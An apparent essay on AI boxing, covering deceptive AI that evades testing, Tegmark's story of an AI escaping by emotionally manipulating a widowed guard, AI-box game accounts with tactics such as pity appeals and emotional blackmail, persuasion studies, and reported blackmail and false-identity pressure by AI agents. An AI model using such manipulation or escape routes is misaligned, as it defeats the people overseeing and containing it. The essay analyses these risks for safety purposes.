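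How well testing works depends largely on how consistently the AI can keep up the act. A deceptive AI that slips once in a thousand tests on average has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through ten thousand tests undetected, but testing can't expose one that never slips. Danaher's confidence in ordinary testing therefore seems reasonable if the AI is clumsy at deception, and Bostrom's doubts seem reasonable if it is far better at deceiving people than they are at detecting it. A project may not know when its AI has become that good, especially if the AI is pretending to be less capable than it is.

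More tests of the same kind won't solve this, but staging what looks like an unguarded chance to escape might. A safe AI would report the chance, while an unsafe one might take it. The test only works if the AI believes the chance is real. In Anthropic's experiments, models blackmailed people more often when their written reasoning treated the situation as real, so even current models can behave differently when they suspect a test.

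### The widower on the night shift

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) tells a story about an AI that escapes by exploiting a guard's affections. A secretive team called the Omegas keeps the AI, Prometheus, cut off from the internet, although its file system holds a large part of the world's data. Prometheus works out who its keepers are and picks the one who seems easiest to manipulate, Steve, whose wife recently died in a traffic accident.

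Steve is doing routine maintenance one night when his late wife appears on the screen. She says Prometheus has brought her back and begs him to type "yes" if he is there. The rules forbid him to tell the AI anything about himself, but Prometheus has never asked for anything improper before, and the team has begun to relax. He types "yes". She then asks him to turn on the camera, and he hesitates before doing so.

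Prometheus has built her from online videos, her Facebook page and her own books and stories, so at first it knows almost nothing about the couple's private life. It watches Steve to learn which of her mannerisms he recognises, and keeps him too busy with tears and affection to ask awkward questions. By the morning he thinks of her as being like a stroke survivor who needs his help to recover her memories, and they agree to tell nobody.

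The following night Steve brings in her old laptop and connects it to the terminal so that she can read her diaries and emails. This seems safe, because the laptop is offline and the building blocks wireless signals. Prometheus breaks into it within seconds and hides software on it. At home, Steve switches off his wireless network before opening the laptop, but the hidden software gets out through a neighbour's. It soon spreads to computers around the world, which attack the Omegas' system from the outside, where it is weaker. Prometheus is free before Steve has finished watching the video message his wife left him.

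Steve never decides to release the AI, and she never asks him to. If she had, he might have remembered what he was guarding. She asks for a word, then the camera, then the laptop, and each time he breaks the rules a little further and has more to hide from his colleagues. The story gives a plausible account of how love could make a guard careless, but it is poor evidence that love would make him open the box knowingly.

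The AI's good record also helps it. If Prometheus had been asking for cameras and laptops since its first week, the Omegas would have been wary, and Steve might have reported that his wife had appeared instead of answering her.

It also takes Prometheus only two nights, because it exploits a bond Steve already had with a real woman instead of building a new one. Most gatekeepers wouldn't give an AI such a bond to exploit, or the videos and books to go with it, so it would have to get them to care about it in its own right. That would presumably take much longer.

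### Keeping the conversation short

Tegmark suggests that the Omegas could have required two people at the terminal, recorded everything that happened there, and allowed only typed communication. He doubts that this would have been enough, since an AI with superhuman powers of persuasion might win over the whole group.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advised against long, undirected conversations with an oracle in their 2012 paper. This limits a boxed AI's usefulness less than most restrictions do. An engineer who wants to know why a turbine blade cracks loses very little if she can't also tell the oracle about her divorce, and the oracle can't win her affection by consoling her about it.

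Erasing the AI's memory after each session would also make friendship harder, because the AI couldn't follow up on anything the gatekeeper had told it earlier, such as a hospital appointment. But the gatekeeper would still remember their conversations, and might feel sorry for a friend who forgot him after every session.

Tegmark's typing rule and the advice about conversation are both based on the idea that people get attached by talking about personal matters, and more easily to a voice or a face than to text. A large trial with a real chatbot suggests that attachment is more complicated.

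### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a trial run by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 adults agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The model was GPT-4o, and users later protested its withdrawal from ChatGPT.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot: text, a neutral professional voice, or a voice instructed to be warmer and more expressive. They also assigned each person one of three kinds of conversation. Some people discussed whatever they liked, some got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and some got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

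According to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the researchers had registered in advance several questions, including whether these differences would affect emotional dependence. They measured dependence with a questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5, about how much people felt they needed the chatbot and how distressed they were at being separated from it.

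Most people didn't become very dependent. After the first week the average dependence score was 1.45, close to the bottom of the scale. But by the end, people who had spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they saw less of other people. That doesn't prove the extra time was responsible, because participants chose how long to talk, and somebody who is growing attached to a chatbot will want to talk to it more.

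The comparisons between the versions are better evidence, because the researchers assigned the versions at random. After allowing for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people who typed were slightly more dependent than people who used either voice. Relative to text, the coefficient on the five-point scale was −0.11 for the warm voice and −0.07 for the neutral one. People who typed also revealed more about themselves. The researchers wondered whether typing felt more private or let people imagine whatever personality suited them. A typing-only terminal would have kept Steve's wife off the screen, but it may do little to stop a gatekeeper from confiding in the AI.

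Contrary to what the advice to oracle-keepers might suggest, people given personal topics ended the trial less dependent on the chatbot than those who talked about whatever they liked, though a little lonelier. Among people who talked for longer each day, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence. Perhaps people come to rely on a chatbot partly because it is useful, in which case a gatekeeper who only asks it about turbine blades could still come to feel that he can't manage without it.

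These effects were small, and a directed conversation still gives the AI fewer secrets to use. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show how the participants would have fared without one.

Some people seemed more susceptible than others. Those who had previously used companion chatbots, which companies design to act as friends or partners, ended up more dependent. So did people who trusted the chatbot more, thought of it as a friend, or felt that it shared their emotions. A project could cautiously consider this when choosing gatekeepers. Fang and colleagues were exploring many possible associations, and they asked about trust only at the end, so dependence may have led to trust rather than the other way round.

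A gatekeeper would have far more contact with an AI than the participants did. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole four weeks, which a full-time gatekeeper would exceed in one morning. Even the heaviest user, at just under 28 minutes a day, spent about thirteen hours in total, less than two working days. The low scores may therefore be only mildly reassuring about someone who works with an AI all year.

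The researchers also never had the chatbot ask for anything. Needing or missing a chatbot doesn't show that someone would break a serious rule for it. Earlier research on Replika, a companion app, is more relevant to the worry about a gatekeeper. According to Fang and colleagues, people who depended on Replika often saw it as having needs and emotions that they had to attend to. Someone who feels responsible for an AI would find it painful to refuse its request to be let out, even if it never argued that its confinement was wrong.

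### Who wants the bond?

People can become attached to an AI that never tried to win their affection. A company that earns more when people stay longer has a reason to discourage them from leaving, and De Freitas and colleagues have studied companion apps that do this. The motive in such a case is the company's, and the app needn't have any plans for its users, let alone a plan to get them to free it.

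Flattery can come about in a similar way. Fang and colleagues cite research showing that chatbots mirror the mood of users' messages and tend to echo their beliefs, even false ones. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and developers train a model on those ratings, the model will learn to agree. A gatekeeper who heard every day how perceptive he was might trust the AI's judgement too much, even though the AI had learned to flatter in training and was not trying to escape.

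An AI that wanted to be released would have to be more selective. It would need to choose the right person, remember what moved him, hide their closeness from his colleagues and use his affection to get him to take one particular action. Steve's wife does all of this. The secrecy is especially important, because a colleague who heard about her would have seen the danger at once.

In the trial, ChatGPT often encouraged people to connect with others, which an AI trying to isolate its gatekeeper would be unlikely to do. An automatic classifier judged that about 23% of its messages in the text version reminded people of the value of human connections, and that about 15% suggested social activities. These are averages for one product, and the classifier may have misjudged some messages, but they fit a chatbot that people grow attached to as a side effect better than one that is trying to win their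 affection.

There is some evidence of AI agents deceiving people to achieve a goal. In tests that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, an agent used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused. Pressure from invented strangers is a much cruder approach than friendship, and the maintainer had no reason to feel he owed them anything.

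## Was there thought to be an argument no human could resist?

The boldest claim by writers on AI boxing was that a mind far above ours could "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". Yudkowsky put that claim into the dialogue that introduced his game in 2002, but he never specified what the AI would write. This left a gatekeeper much less to prepare for than bribes, pleas and threats did, since writers had described what the AI might say when using those. Yudkowsky replied "Learn to respect the unknown unknowns" to readers who wondered how he had talked his way out when he played the AI himself.

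Yudkowsky seems to have used "take over" to mean persuasion. The phrase could also describe a message that makes the gatekeeper type the release command without deciding to, much as flashing lights can set off a seizure. But in the dialogue the AI makes the guard want to let it out, and under the rules of the game it wins only if the gatekeeper releases it voluntarily. Tricking him into typing "You are out" in answer to another question doesn't count.

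Such an argument would only have to persuade the AI's own gatekeeper, and it might not persuade his colleagues. Unlike a bribe or a threat, it also doesn't require the AI to be able to follow through on anything. The hard part is finding the argument, because nobody knows what it would be.

### How would the AI find the words?

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested in their 2012 paper on oracles that the AI might build a model of each person's weak points. This assumes that the AI has enough information about the person, when it may have only what he types. It also assumes that any weakness can be used to get him to open the box. The AI might correctly conclude that a man is vain and lonely and still not know how to get him to do more than keep talking.

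People who play the AI-box game think it helps to know the gatekeeper personally. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a player's account, advises against playing with friends, partly because a friend can tailor arguments better. It also says the gatekeeper will feel more empathy for a friend, so if a friend won, it would be unclear whether the tailored arguments or the empathy had mattered.

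Bostrom discussed persuasion more generally in *Superintelligence*, listing social manipulation among six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to that chapter, the AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer what people do. An AI that lacked social skills but was good at AI research might build them for itself. Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

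That definition compares the AI with other persuaders, so it leaves open how far anybody can be persuaded. An AI might be more persuasive than every advertiser, preacher and hostage negotiator put together and still fail with a guard who is too stubborn for anyone to persuade.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a related objection in a review of the book. He doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, where the elephant has a far bigger brain but no particular power over the mouse.

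The AI might also rehearse by simulating the gatekeeper, trying conversations on the simulation until one worked, and then repeating that one with the real gatekeeper. This would solve a problem for Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner, which gets few attempts because its guards are so slow. The simulation would only have to type what the gatekeeper would type, so it wouldn't need to be the perfect copy that Armstrong's torture threat called for.

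If simulating a gatekeeper's mind takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, a million two-hour rehearsals would need about 1.4% of the computing used to train Grok 4. At 10¹⁸ operations a second, they would need about fourteen times as much computing as Grok 4's training. A cruder imitation, such as a language model playing the gatekeeper, would take far less computing.

The simulation's accuracy is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the computing power it needs. Suppose one argument in a million would work on the real gatekeeper, but the simulated one also gives in to one in ten thousand of the arguments that wouldn't. Rehearsing a million arguments would then turn up about one real success and a hundred false ones. If the AI picked one of these, it would have about a 1% chance of success, and a failed attempt would put the gatekeeper on his guard. Repeating the rehearsals would remove random errors,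 but it wouldn't help if the simulation were consistently easier to persuade than the man.

Rehearsing on even a perfectly accurate simulation of the gatekeeper can find a winning argument only if one exists. If the gatekeeper would refuse every argument, the simulation would too, however many the AI tried.

### Unknown unknowns

*Shut up and do the impossible!* quotes a sceptic who had heard that Yudkowsky won as the AI and couldn't imagine anyone being that convincing without offering a tangible incentive. His failure to imagine it, like that of the first speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue, is weak evidence that it can't be done.

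Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret because he expected anyone who read about a gatekeeper losing to say they would never have fallen for the AI's argument. As long as they don't know what happened to the gatekeeper, he wrote, "they can't argue themselves into believing it wouldn't happen to them." He had a point, since people are poor judges of what would persuade them after two hours of conversation. But the secrecy also means that nobody can examine the argument and find that it was bad.

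The number of possible messages also leaves the question open. There are about 10²⁹⁵⁴ ways to fill a page of 2,000 characters using thirty letters and punctuation marks. Most are gibberish, but nobody could read even a tiny fraction of the rest, so nobody can rule out that one of them would work on a given gatekeeper. But the number of candidates doesn't show that any of them would work, since none of those pages would open a locked safe if read aloud to it.

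Yudkowsky's two speakers disagree about what kind of contest persuasion is. The second thinks guarding the box is like chess, where a much stronger player will nearly always beat a weaker one. The first thinks it is like noughts and crosses, where a child who has learned the game can hold any opponent to a draw because there is no winning move to find.

If an AI talked a determined gatekeeper into releasing it, that would refute anyone who had said it was impossible, but if it failed, a believer in an irresistible argument could always say that a cleverer AI would have succeeded. Because no failure can count against this belief, it deserves some suspicion, though it may still be true. It is reasonable to design a box as though such an argument might exist, but not to treat its existence as established.

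### The gatekeeper who keeps saying no

The rules allow the gatekeeper to resist by "logic, illogic, simple refusal to be convinced", and even by dropping out of character. Another sceptic quoted in *Shut up and do the impossible!* thought this made the game trivial, because he could type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages.

The rules require the gatekeeper to talk to the AI, so he can't turn away from the terminal and listen to classical music.

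A gatekeeper who reads every word can still refuse to let the AI out, even if he can't refute its argument. Similarly, someone who can't find the flaw in Zeno's proof that motion is impossible can still reject its conclusion, because he is more confident that people move than that he could spot every mistake in a clever proof.

The gatekeeper also knows that a hostile AI would argue for its release much as a safe one would, so the more persuasive he thinks the AI is, the less its arguments should move him. A gatekeeper who fully accepted Yudkowsky's view of the AI's powers would therefore have good reason to ignore everything it said about letting it out.

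A gatekeeper who refuses whatever the AI says will also refuse when it is telling the truth and people are dying for lack of its help. Since he no longer judges whether to release it, a project that wants to release it one day would have to base that decision on something other than what the AI says, such as an inspection of its code.

The policy also works only if the gatekeeper sticks to it, and his resolve is part of the mind that the AI is trying to change. A smoker who has given up can refuse every cigarette, but many smokers start again, and most of them weren't lying when they said they had stopped. Similarly, the gatekeeper can always say no, but that doesn't reliably predict that he will.

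Nobody can run an experiment with a superintelligence, but researchers have measured how well language models change people's minds and whether the models use the tactics that the classical writers imagined.

### Does it help to know the person?

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether personal information made a model more persuasive. In the study, 900 people debated social and political questions for about ten minutes, against either another participant or GPT-4. In some debates the opponent also received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Everyone rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

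People who debated GPT-4 when it had the personal facts had 81% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's side than people who debated an ordinary human opponent. The range of uncertainty was wide, from 26% to 161%. If half the people in the human debates finished above a given level of agreement, about 64% would do so after debating GPT-4. Human opponents who received the same facts did no better than those who didn't.

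This experiment can't establish that tailoring arguments to personal facts helped GPT-4. It originally found a significant difference between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error, and the difference was no longer significant in the corrected analysis (*P* = 0.07). The experiment may have had too few debates to tell whether the facts helped, with only 50 in each of its twelve conditions.

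A much larger project had already found that tailoring made little difference. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK each talked to one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation.

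The researchers tried several ways of personalising the model's arguments. They gave it the person's opinion and reasons, trained it on conversations that included such details, and used a second model that also had these details to choose its replies. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average across all the methods, and no method added as much as one point in any experiment.

The results can't rule out that deep knowledge of a person would help, because a superintelligence that had watched someone for months would know far more than his age, his politics and a paragraph about his views. But they count against the common assumption that a persuader gets most of its power from finding each person's weak spot.

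### What made the models more persuasive

Bigger models persuaded only slightly better than small ones, though the gap should have been large if persuasive power kept growing with intelligence. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points. On that trend, raising the average shift from 12 points to 50 would take about twenty-four tenfold increases. That is too far to extrapolate reliably, but the trend makes size alone look like an unpromising route to an irresistible argument.

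The trend was also clear only among models the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Among models companies had trained by their own methods, larger ones weren't reliably more persuasive. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* likewise found no significant differences between three families of models, though it included only three to five studies of each.

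Training could matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing.

One of the researchers' methods was a little like rehearsal. They trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. Before each turn, the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies, and the predictor chose the most promising. This added 2.3 points for open-source models but only about 0.6 for models that companies had already refined, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. These measured gains were modest, though a superintelligence that rehearsed whole conversations on an accurate simulation of one man might do far better.

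Giving people information worked best. When the researchers told the models to focus on facts and evidence, the average shift was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told the models only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals framed to suit the listener's values did worse than that simple instruction, and so did deep canvassing, a technique campaigners use to draw out people's own experiences.

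The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. About 30% of the checkable claims made in those conditions were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

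### Champions and canvassers

None of this shows how the models compare with skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

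The models, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, beat every group on political issues:

| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

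Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then used about 50% more facts per conversation, but they didn't become significantly more persuasive, and the AI kept a lead of 4.1 points.

The AI lost its lead and only matched the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly a debater's length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. With the limits, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the experiments, the number of claims a group made was closely correlated with how persuasive it was.

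These models won by giving a great many ordinary reasons very quickly. In the classical picture, the AI instead thinks for the equivalent of years and then types the one sentence its guard can't resist. A project could take away the models' advantage in speed and volume by limiting how fast and how much its AI can write, but the AI would still argue as well as a coached champion.

The last experiment tested whether people would give money, since changing an opinion on a questionnaire costs nothing. People talked for about ten minutes with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. Claude persuaded more people to donate than the canvassers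 did, and its donors also gave more.

When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision to donate after about four and a half months.

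### From the average listener to the guard

These experiments are good evidence that current models can, on average, persuade people in writing better than human experts can when those people have little at stake. Many people would have doubted this a few years ago. But the experiments don't show that a model can persuade any person it chooses, even one firmly resolved to refuse.

The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. Nobody had told them to resist or warned them that giving in might be disastrous. In the 2026 experiments, they weren't told whether they were talking to an AI. Losing up to £1 of a bonus is also a very small sacrifice compared with a gatekeeper losing his job or endangering everyone he knows.

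Even so, slightly more than half of the people who began by opposing the view the AI argued for didn't end up supporting it, although they had made no promise to resist. The other 48% did, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

A gatekeeper would probably know more about the subject than most participants did. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller with better-informed people, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 for the less informed. Salvi and colleagues found no significant advantage for GPT-4 on strongly held opinions, but their estimate was still 64% higher odds, with very wide uncertainty, so it would be rash to conclude that conviction protects people.

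Knowing that he is talking to an AI may not protect the gatekeeper much. In the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran, people who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its side than people who thought it was human. This doesn't show that the belief made them more willing to agree, because they may have guessed that it was an AI from how good its arguments were.

Because the effects fade, a project could require a gatekeeper who decides to release the AI to spend several months away from it and then decide again. That would give a passing enthusiasm time to wear off, as long as nobody brought him messages from the AI in the meantime.

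An AI that can't persuade one person to release it may still be able to persuade another. If twenty people each have the power to release it, and each has an independent 5% chance of giving in, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of them will. If release instead requires two particular people to act together, the chance falls to 0.25%. That chance would be higher if both had heard the same arguments, and higher still if the AI had persuaded one of them to help persuade the other.

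## What did people who played the AI try, and what do their games show?

Yudkowsky offered to play a boxed AI against people who doubted that one could persuade a gatekeeper to release it. Others then played the game too, and most of their accounts appeared on LessWrong. Both players know that nothing will escape if the gatekeeper gives in.

### The rules

In the first two games, Yudkowsky and his opponents agreed only to talk for at least two hours and to keep the conversation secret. After the second game, he wrote a protocol for future players.

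Under the protocol, the players announce the game in a public forum and then meet in a private text channel. The AI player pays the gatekeeper a small sum if the AI stays in the box. The AI player may lie about anything and promise anything within the story, but may not use real bribes or threats, such as offering $100 after the game or sending thugs. Afterwards the players report only the result, unless both agree to say more.

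Only a voluntary release counts, so the gatekeeper hasn't lost if he accepts a blueprint for a machine that a real AI could use to escape, or if he gives the AI a limited internet connection.

The rules also restrict the gatekeeper a good deal. He can't arrange to destroy the AI's hardware as soon as it argues for its freedom, so he can't use Yudkowsky's own answer to threats, always pressing reset, until the minimum time is up. He can't consult real friends. If he asks for a week to think, the AI player can say that a week has passed and carry on. The game therefore leaves out most precautions a sensible project would take, such as requiring a second gatekeeper or a long break before any release.

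Yudkowsky was testing a narrower claim. He wanted opponents who proposed boxing a superhuman AI and said they couldn't imagine how it would persuade them. He suggested harder versions, including one in which the AI had to win over a committee, but said he didn't have time to run them himself.

### A cure that works because the AI player says so

The AI player can announce a working cure for cancer and also decides how every test turns out, so the gatekeeper can't reply that he tried the cure and it killed all the patients. If he examines the AI's source code, the AI player tells him what he finds there. He also can't say that the project deliberately built a hostile AI unless the AI player has made that part of the story.

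The AI player therefore never has to keep a promise, and the gatekeeper accepts much of what the player claims without proof. The game mainly tests how well the AI player can persuade by talking. But the gatekeeper doesn't have to conclude that an AI with a working cure is benevolent, and the protocol repeatedly states that he doesn't have to care what the AI player has established.

These concessions help the AI player less than they seem to. Any cure the AI offers is fictional, so the person playing the gatekeeper loses nothing by turning it down, and he has no reason to fear the AI's revenge. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky dismissed guesses that he had won by offering a trillion dollars or threatening to destroy the world, because the gatekeeper would probably keep refusing. A real gatekeeper offered a proven cure would find it much harder to refuse.

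The game is therefore a poor test of bribes and threats, but a better test of appeals that affect the player as well as his character. People pity characters in novels, and a clever argument can confuse someone who knows it is part of a game.

### Yudkowsky's five games

Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July. Both released him. Before his game, McFadzean knew that Russell had given in, but said this wasn't proof and that he still couldn't imagine anything that would persuade him.

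People then offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could beat them. He thought they were more curious than convinced they would win, but the money tempted him. After checking that they could afford to lose it, he played three more games. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked "the person I turned into when I started to lose".

The only hint he has given about his method is that there was "no super-clever special trick" and he did it "the hard way". If so, his wins suggest that hard work and ordinary persuasion can succeed, and they give little support to the idea of a single sentence that no human could resist.

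He won both of the games played for small sums but only one of the three played for large sums. This suggests that gatekeepers resist harder when they have more to lose, but five games are too few to establish it. If the stakes made no difference, three wins placed at random among five games would include both of the small-sum games 30% of the time.

The gatekeeper who lost the first expensive game gave a better reason to think the money mattered. They later wrote on LessWrong that they had gone in intending to be indifferent to the stakes, because they wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. They doubted that he could beat anyone with a real motive to win, whether money or status.

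Another participant in that discussion replied that money makes the game less realistic. A gatekeeper might come to believe that releasing the AI would be best for the imaginary world, but refuse because he doesn't want to lose his bet. On this view, the most realistic game has no stakes, as long as the gatekeeper can pretend that the situation is real. But it is hard for someone in a chat room to take the decision as seriously as a real gatekeeper would.

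### Tuxedage and the veteran gatekeeper

Tuxedage, a LessWrong user, lost his first game as the AI early in 2013 and vowed never to play again. About seven months later he played twice more. In the first of these, he was the gatekeeper and took 80 minutes to persuade the AI player to stay in the box and concede.

Tuxedage then played as the AI against SoundLogic, who had won every previous game as a gatekeeper and had $40 at stake. SoundLogic initially gave Tuxedage a 1% chance of winning, and raised it to 10% after hearing about his earlier games.

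Tuxedage had looked into SoundLogic's reasoning and personality, including his opinions on AI. He prepared 30 to 40 approaches, including logical arguments, pleading, demands and emotional blackmail, though he expected to have time for no more than eight. He moved through them quickly to give SoundLogic little time to think. SoundLogic gave in before Tuxedage reached the approaches he was saving for last.

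Tuxedage played under his own version of the rules. He thought Yudkowsky's protocol let the gatekeeper answer every message with "k" without considering it, or chat to other people during the game, so he banned both. He also required the gatekeeper to respond to the AI. These changes make for a better conversation, but they remove some of the easiest ways for the gatekeeper to resist being hurried.

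He said a high proportion of his arguments were tailored to SoundLogic. Tailoring added very little in the large experiments on political persuasion. We can't tell from one game whether SoundLogic would have held out against arguments written for somebody else.

The defeat led SoundLogic to raise his estimate of a real oracle AI's chance of beating him in a similar contest from 30% to between 99% and 100%. That is a large change to base on one loss to a human in a game where nothing dangerous could escape.

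He was less sure about his decision to release the AI. In the discussion under *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, readers asked whether he still endorsed it. At first he wasn't certain, but after "a fair bit of thought" he said he didn't. He said the game had brought on a phase in which he wanted to let the AI out. The game has no waiting period, which might have given that phase time to pass.

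Tuxedage lost his next two games, one of them against Alexei, who had said it wasn't that hard to say no. By the end of 2013 Tuxedage put his record at three wins and three losses, though it isn't clear whether this included his win as a gatekeeper.

### A game with a published log

*How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) gives the most detailed account of a win. The AI player published the logs with the gatekeeper's consent. The two had role-played together online for years. The AI player expected to lose, and the gatekeeper put his own chance of losing at 0%.

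The gatekeeper played the head of the project. For about two hours he controlled the conversation, mostly by asking the AI questions about ethics, and the person playing the AI struggled to bring it back to release.

When they did discuss release, the AI mainly argued that its confinement was cruel because it was cut off from nearly everything it could sense. It added that this might wear down its ability to work. The operators could fix this by restoring it from a backup, and it became frightened that they had already done so and it couldn't remember. It wanted the gatekeeper to tell it that this was the first time. He ran out of replies, became confused and let it out. He said afterwards that his mistake was discussing release at all.

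The AI player had agreed at the start to lose if the AI was still in the box after two and a half hours. According to pinkgothic, the gatekeeper released the AI after two hours and 32 minutes and said he hadn't thought to check the clock. By then he had already won under the agreed time limit. Yudkowsky's protocol allows a game to run over if the gatekeeper keeps talking, so the AI player's win may still count.

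Another member of the LessWrong community reviewed the game and accepted the result with one reservation. The players had agreed beforehand that the AI's engineers were competent, which may have made the gatekeeper more willing to believe that the AI was safe. The gatekeeper's computer also restarted during the game, leaving a gap in the log that the players filled from memory. The winner felt like a fraud for days and three months later still thought the win had come "by chance, not skill".

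The appeal needed no special knowledge, and any chatbot could type it. One reader concluded that a boxed AI wouldn't have to be superintelligent, only intelligent enough for people to accept that it was sentient. But in one of the results Caviola reports, an AI's claim to be sentient hardly changed how sentient people thought it was. Someone playing a game, though, can accept the claim as part of the story and feel sorry for the character.

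### A defeat at home

In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes a game against a housemate called Ra, played from separate rooms with no money at stake. Datawitch had thought it impossible to lose to somebody of roughly equal ability. The game lasted about four hours, twice the minimum, and left Datawitch exhausted and hardly able to believe what had happened.

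The account doesn't reveal what Ra said. When readers complained, Datawitch gave a different reason for secrecy from Yudkowsky's. Datawitch said the conversation had included things the gatekeeper wouldn't want posted on LessWrong, and would probably have gone differently without the expectation of privacy. Another reader added that a gatekeeper who expected publication would have a strong incentive not to be known for letting the AI out.

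Open games would be easier to check, but publicity might also stop both players from saying the things that would matter most.

### Players who stayed in the box

AI players have tried less subtle approaches and failed. One falsely warned the gatekeeper that a program was about to send him two and a half hours of the most disgusting text on the internet, and would stop only if he released the AI. The gatekeeper replied "Acknowledged", and the player, who had no other plan, eventually gave up. Even if the threat had worked, it would have revealed little about real boxes, because a real gatekeeper could walk away from the screen.

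Another player faced a gatekeeper who behaved like a government office, announcing that a proposed test was now illegal or that someone else had to be consulted first. After two hours and twenty minutes the AI was still in the box, so under the rules the gatekeeper had won. By then the gatekeeper had given the AI the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and live video from people's phones, and had released nanobots the AI designed into the atmosphere. A real AI that had got that far would hardly need anyone to open the box. The same rules would give Alice a win every time, even though she builds whatever the AI tells her to.

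Justin Corwin played the longest series of games, with 26 trials according to LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing*. Unlike Yudkowsky, whose opponents came to him, Corwin approached his own subjects and set no time limit. His series could be much more informative, since people who volunteer to guard an AI may be unusual. But the wiki gives no success rate for Corwin. It reports only that he and Yudkowsky got out on many occasions and failed on others.

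In the discussion of Tuxedage's wins, someone recalled reading about a similar series by a blogger. They didn't name the blogger, so this may not have been Corwin's series. They remembered, with a memory they called "extremely fallible", that every gatekeeper gave in except a fundamentalist Christian woman who thought AI research was immoral. If the story is true, she held out by refusing to discuss the matter past a certain point.

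### Can anyone trust the results?

Yudkowsky called the results of his games "strictly anecdotal evidence" and left readers to decide whether that was better than no evidence.

Sceptics have suggested that the gatekeepers only pretended to lose. An AI player could have bribed them, or they could have wanted the public to take dangerous AI more seriously. The protocol forbids the AI player from offering real-world considerations, which bans bribes and arguably appeals to good publicity too. But if the conversation is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the players followed this rule.

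One former gatekeeper who had let the AI out argued that Yudkowsky's losses are evidence against collusion, because if Yudkowsky had arranged his wins, he would have had little reason to play two more games for large sums and lose them. The same gatekeeper still supported boxing AI in some circumstances, so whatever happened in the game had not persuaded them to reject boxing altogether.

Players can have an outsider check the conversation without publishing it. Tuxedage showed the log of his win to the gatekeeper who had beaten him in his first game, and that gatekeeper confirmed that both players had followed the rules. A reader of Datawitch's account suggested that a trusted third party could answer a few set questions, such as whether there had been a bribe or whether the gatekeeper had given in as a way to publicize AI safety. Hal Finney, an early reader of Yudkowsky's protocol, proposed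 questioning the gatekeeper in public before the game so everyone could see how firmly he intended to refuse.

None of this would show how often AI players win. Someone who had won as a gatekeeper pointed out that people may not bother to report a result they expected. If the AI wins five games in every hundred, and players report every win but only one loss in ten, readers will see five wins and nine or ten losses and conclude that the AI wins about a third of the time.

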